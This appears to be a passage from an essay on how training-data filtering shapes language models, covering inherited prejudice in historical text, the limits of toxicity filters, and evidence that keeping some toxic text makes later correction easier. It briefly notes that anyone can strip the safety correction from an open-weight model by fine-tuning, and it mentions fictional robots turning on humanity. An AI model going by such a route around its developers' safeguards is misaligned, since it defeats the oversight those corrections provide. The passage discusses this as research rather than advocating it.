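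Old fiction also has artificial beings that turn on people. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots wiping out almost all of humanity, appeared in English in 1923. A model trained on text up to 1930 could therefore have learned that manufactured creatures rebel, although they would appear far less often in its training data than in a modern model's.

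### Prejudice in old text

A date rule removes modern ideas about AI but keeps the moral attitudes of the period. A 2026 analysis by Polay, Farr and Jack examined Talkie's racism and sexism, and an experiment by Yakura and colleagues showed that the model's prejudices are strong enough to affect what people believe about the past. These attitudes can make the model more useful to a historian, but they are a serious fault in an assistant used for help with job applications or medical questions.

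Licence rules have the same side effect when they favour out-of-copyright text. The problem is probably much greater in the German Commons, which relies heavily on historical text, than in the Common Pile, whose training mix contains few old books.

Toxicity filters are a poor defence against prejudice of this kind, because respectable authors often expressed it in polite language. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people it considered feeble-minded. The judgment is in the public domain and has obvious legal and historical value, and a classifier trained on internet abuse would flag little of it. The same is true of many encyclopedia articles on race and advice books for wives. Talkie learned to answer questions partly from books of this kind, so its post-training may have reinforced some of the attitudes it learned in pretraining.

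A developer could try to filter out prejudiced documents by their meaning, but this would remove a large part of the period's law, science and journalism. A general-purpose assistant also needs some of this material. It can't explain the history of forced sterilisation, or recognise an old argument for it in a new form, if its training data contains nothing about the subject.

### When toxic text helps

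Some evidence suggests that a developer should keep part of the toxic text in the training data and correct the model afterwards. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kenneth Li and others, who trained small models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models' output more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove later. After correction, models trained on some toxic text had a better balance between clean output and general ability.

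The proposed reason is that a model trained on very little toxic text may not represent toxicity internally as separate from related things, such as anger, slang or discussion of minorities. Suppressing toxicity in that model then also impairs how it handles those things. With more toxic examples, the model can learn to tell them apart.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model represents toxicity and anger as two directions in its activations, with an angle φ between them, and a developer removes everything that lies along the toxicity direction. The share of the anger signal that remains is

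**√(1 − cos²φ)**

Removing the toxicity direction leaves only 60% of the anger signal if the toxicity and anger directions overlap a lot (cos φ = 0.8), but more than 99% if they barely overlap (cos φ = 0.1). With only 60% left, the model may have trouble writing an angry character or responding to an upset customer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how removing toxicity can do less damage to a model's other abilities when the model represents toxicity more distinctly.

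This finding fits a surprising result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where a model exposed early to bad AI conduct behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model did. By contrast, a model can learn to refuse questions about a forbidden subject without having learned the subject, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models could with medicine.

The right amount of toxic text probably depends on the model and the method of correction. A developer can't assume that the same approach works for prejudice in old books, because abuse has a recognisable style, whereas a calm statement that one race is inferior looks like any other factual claim. The approach also relies on the correction staying in place. A company that runs its own model can ensure this, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can reverse the correction by fine-tuning, and would then have a model that has learned more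 about abuse than a filtered one.
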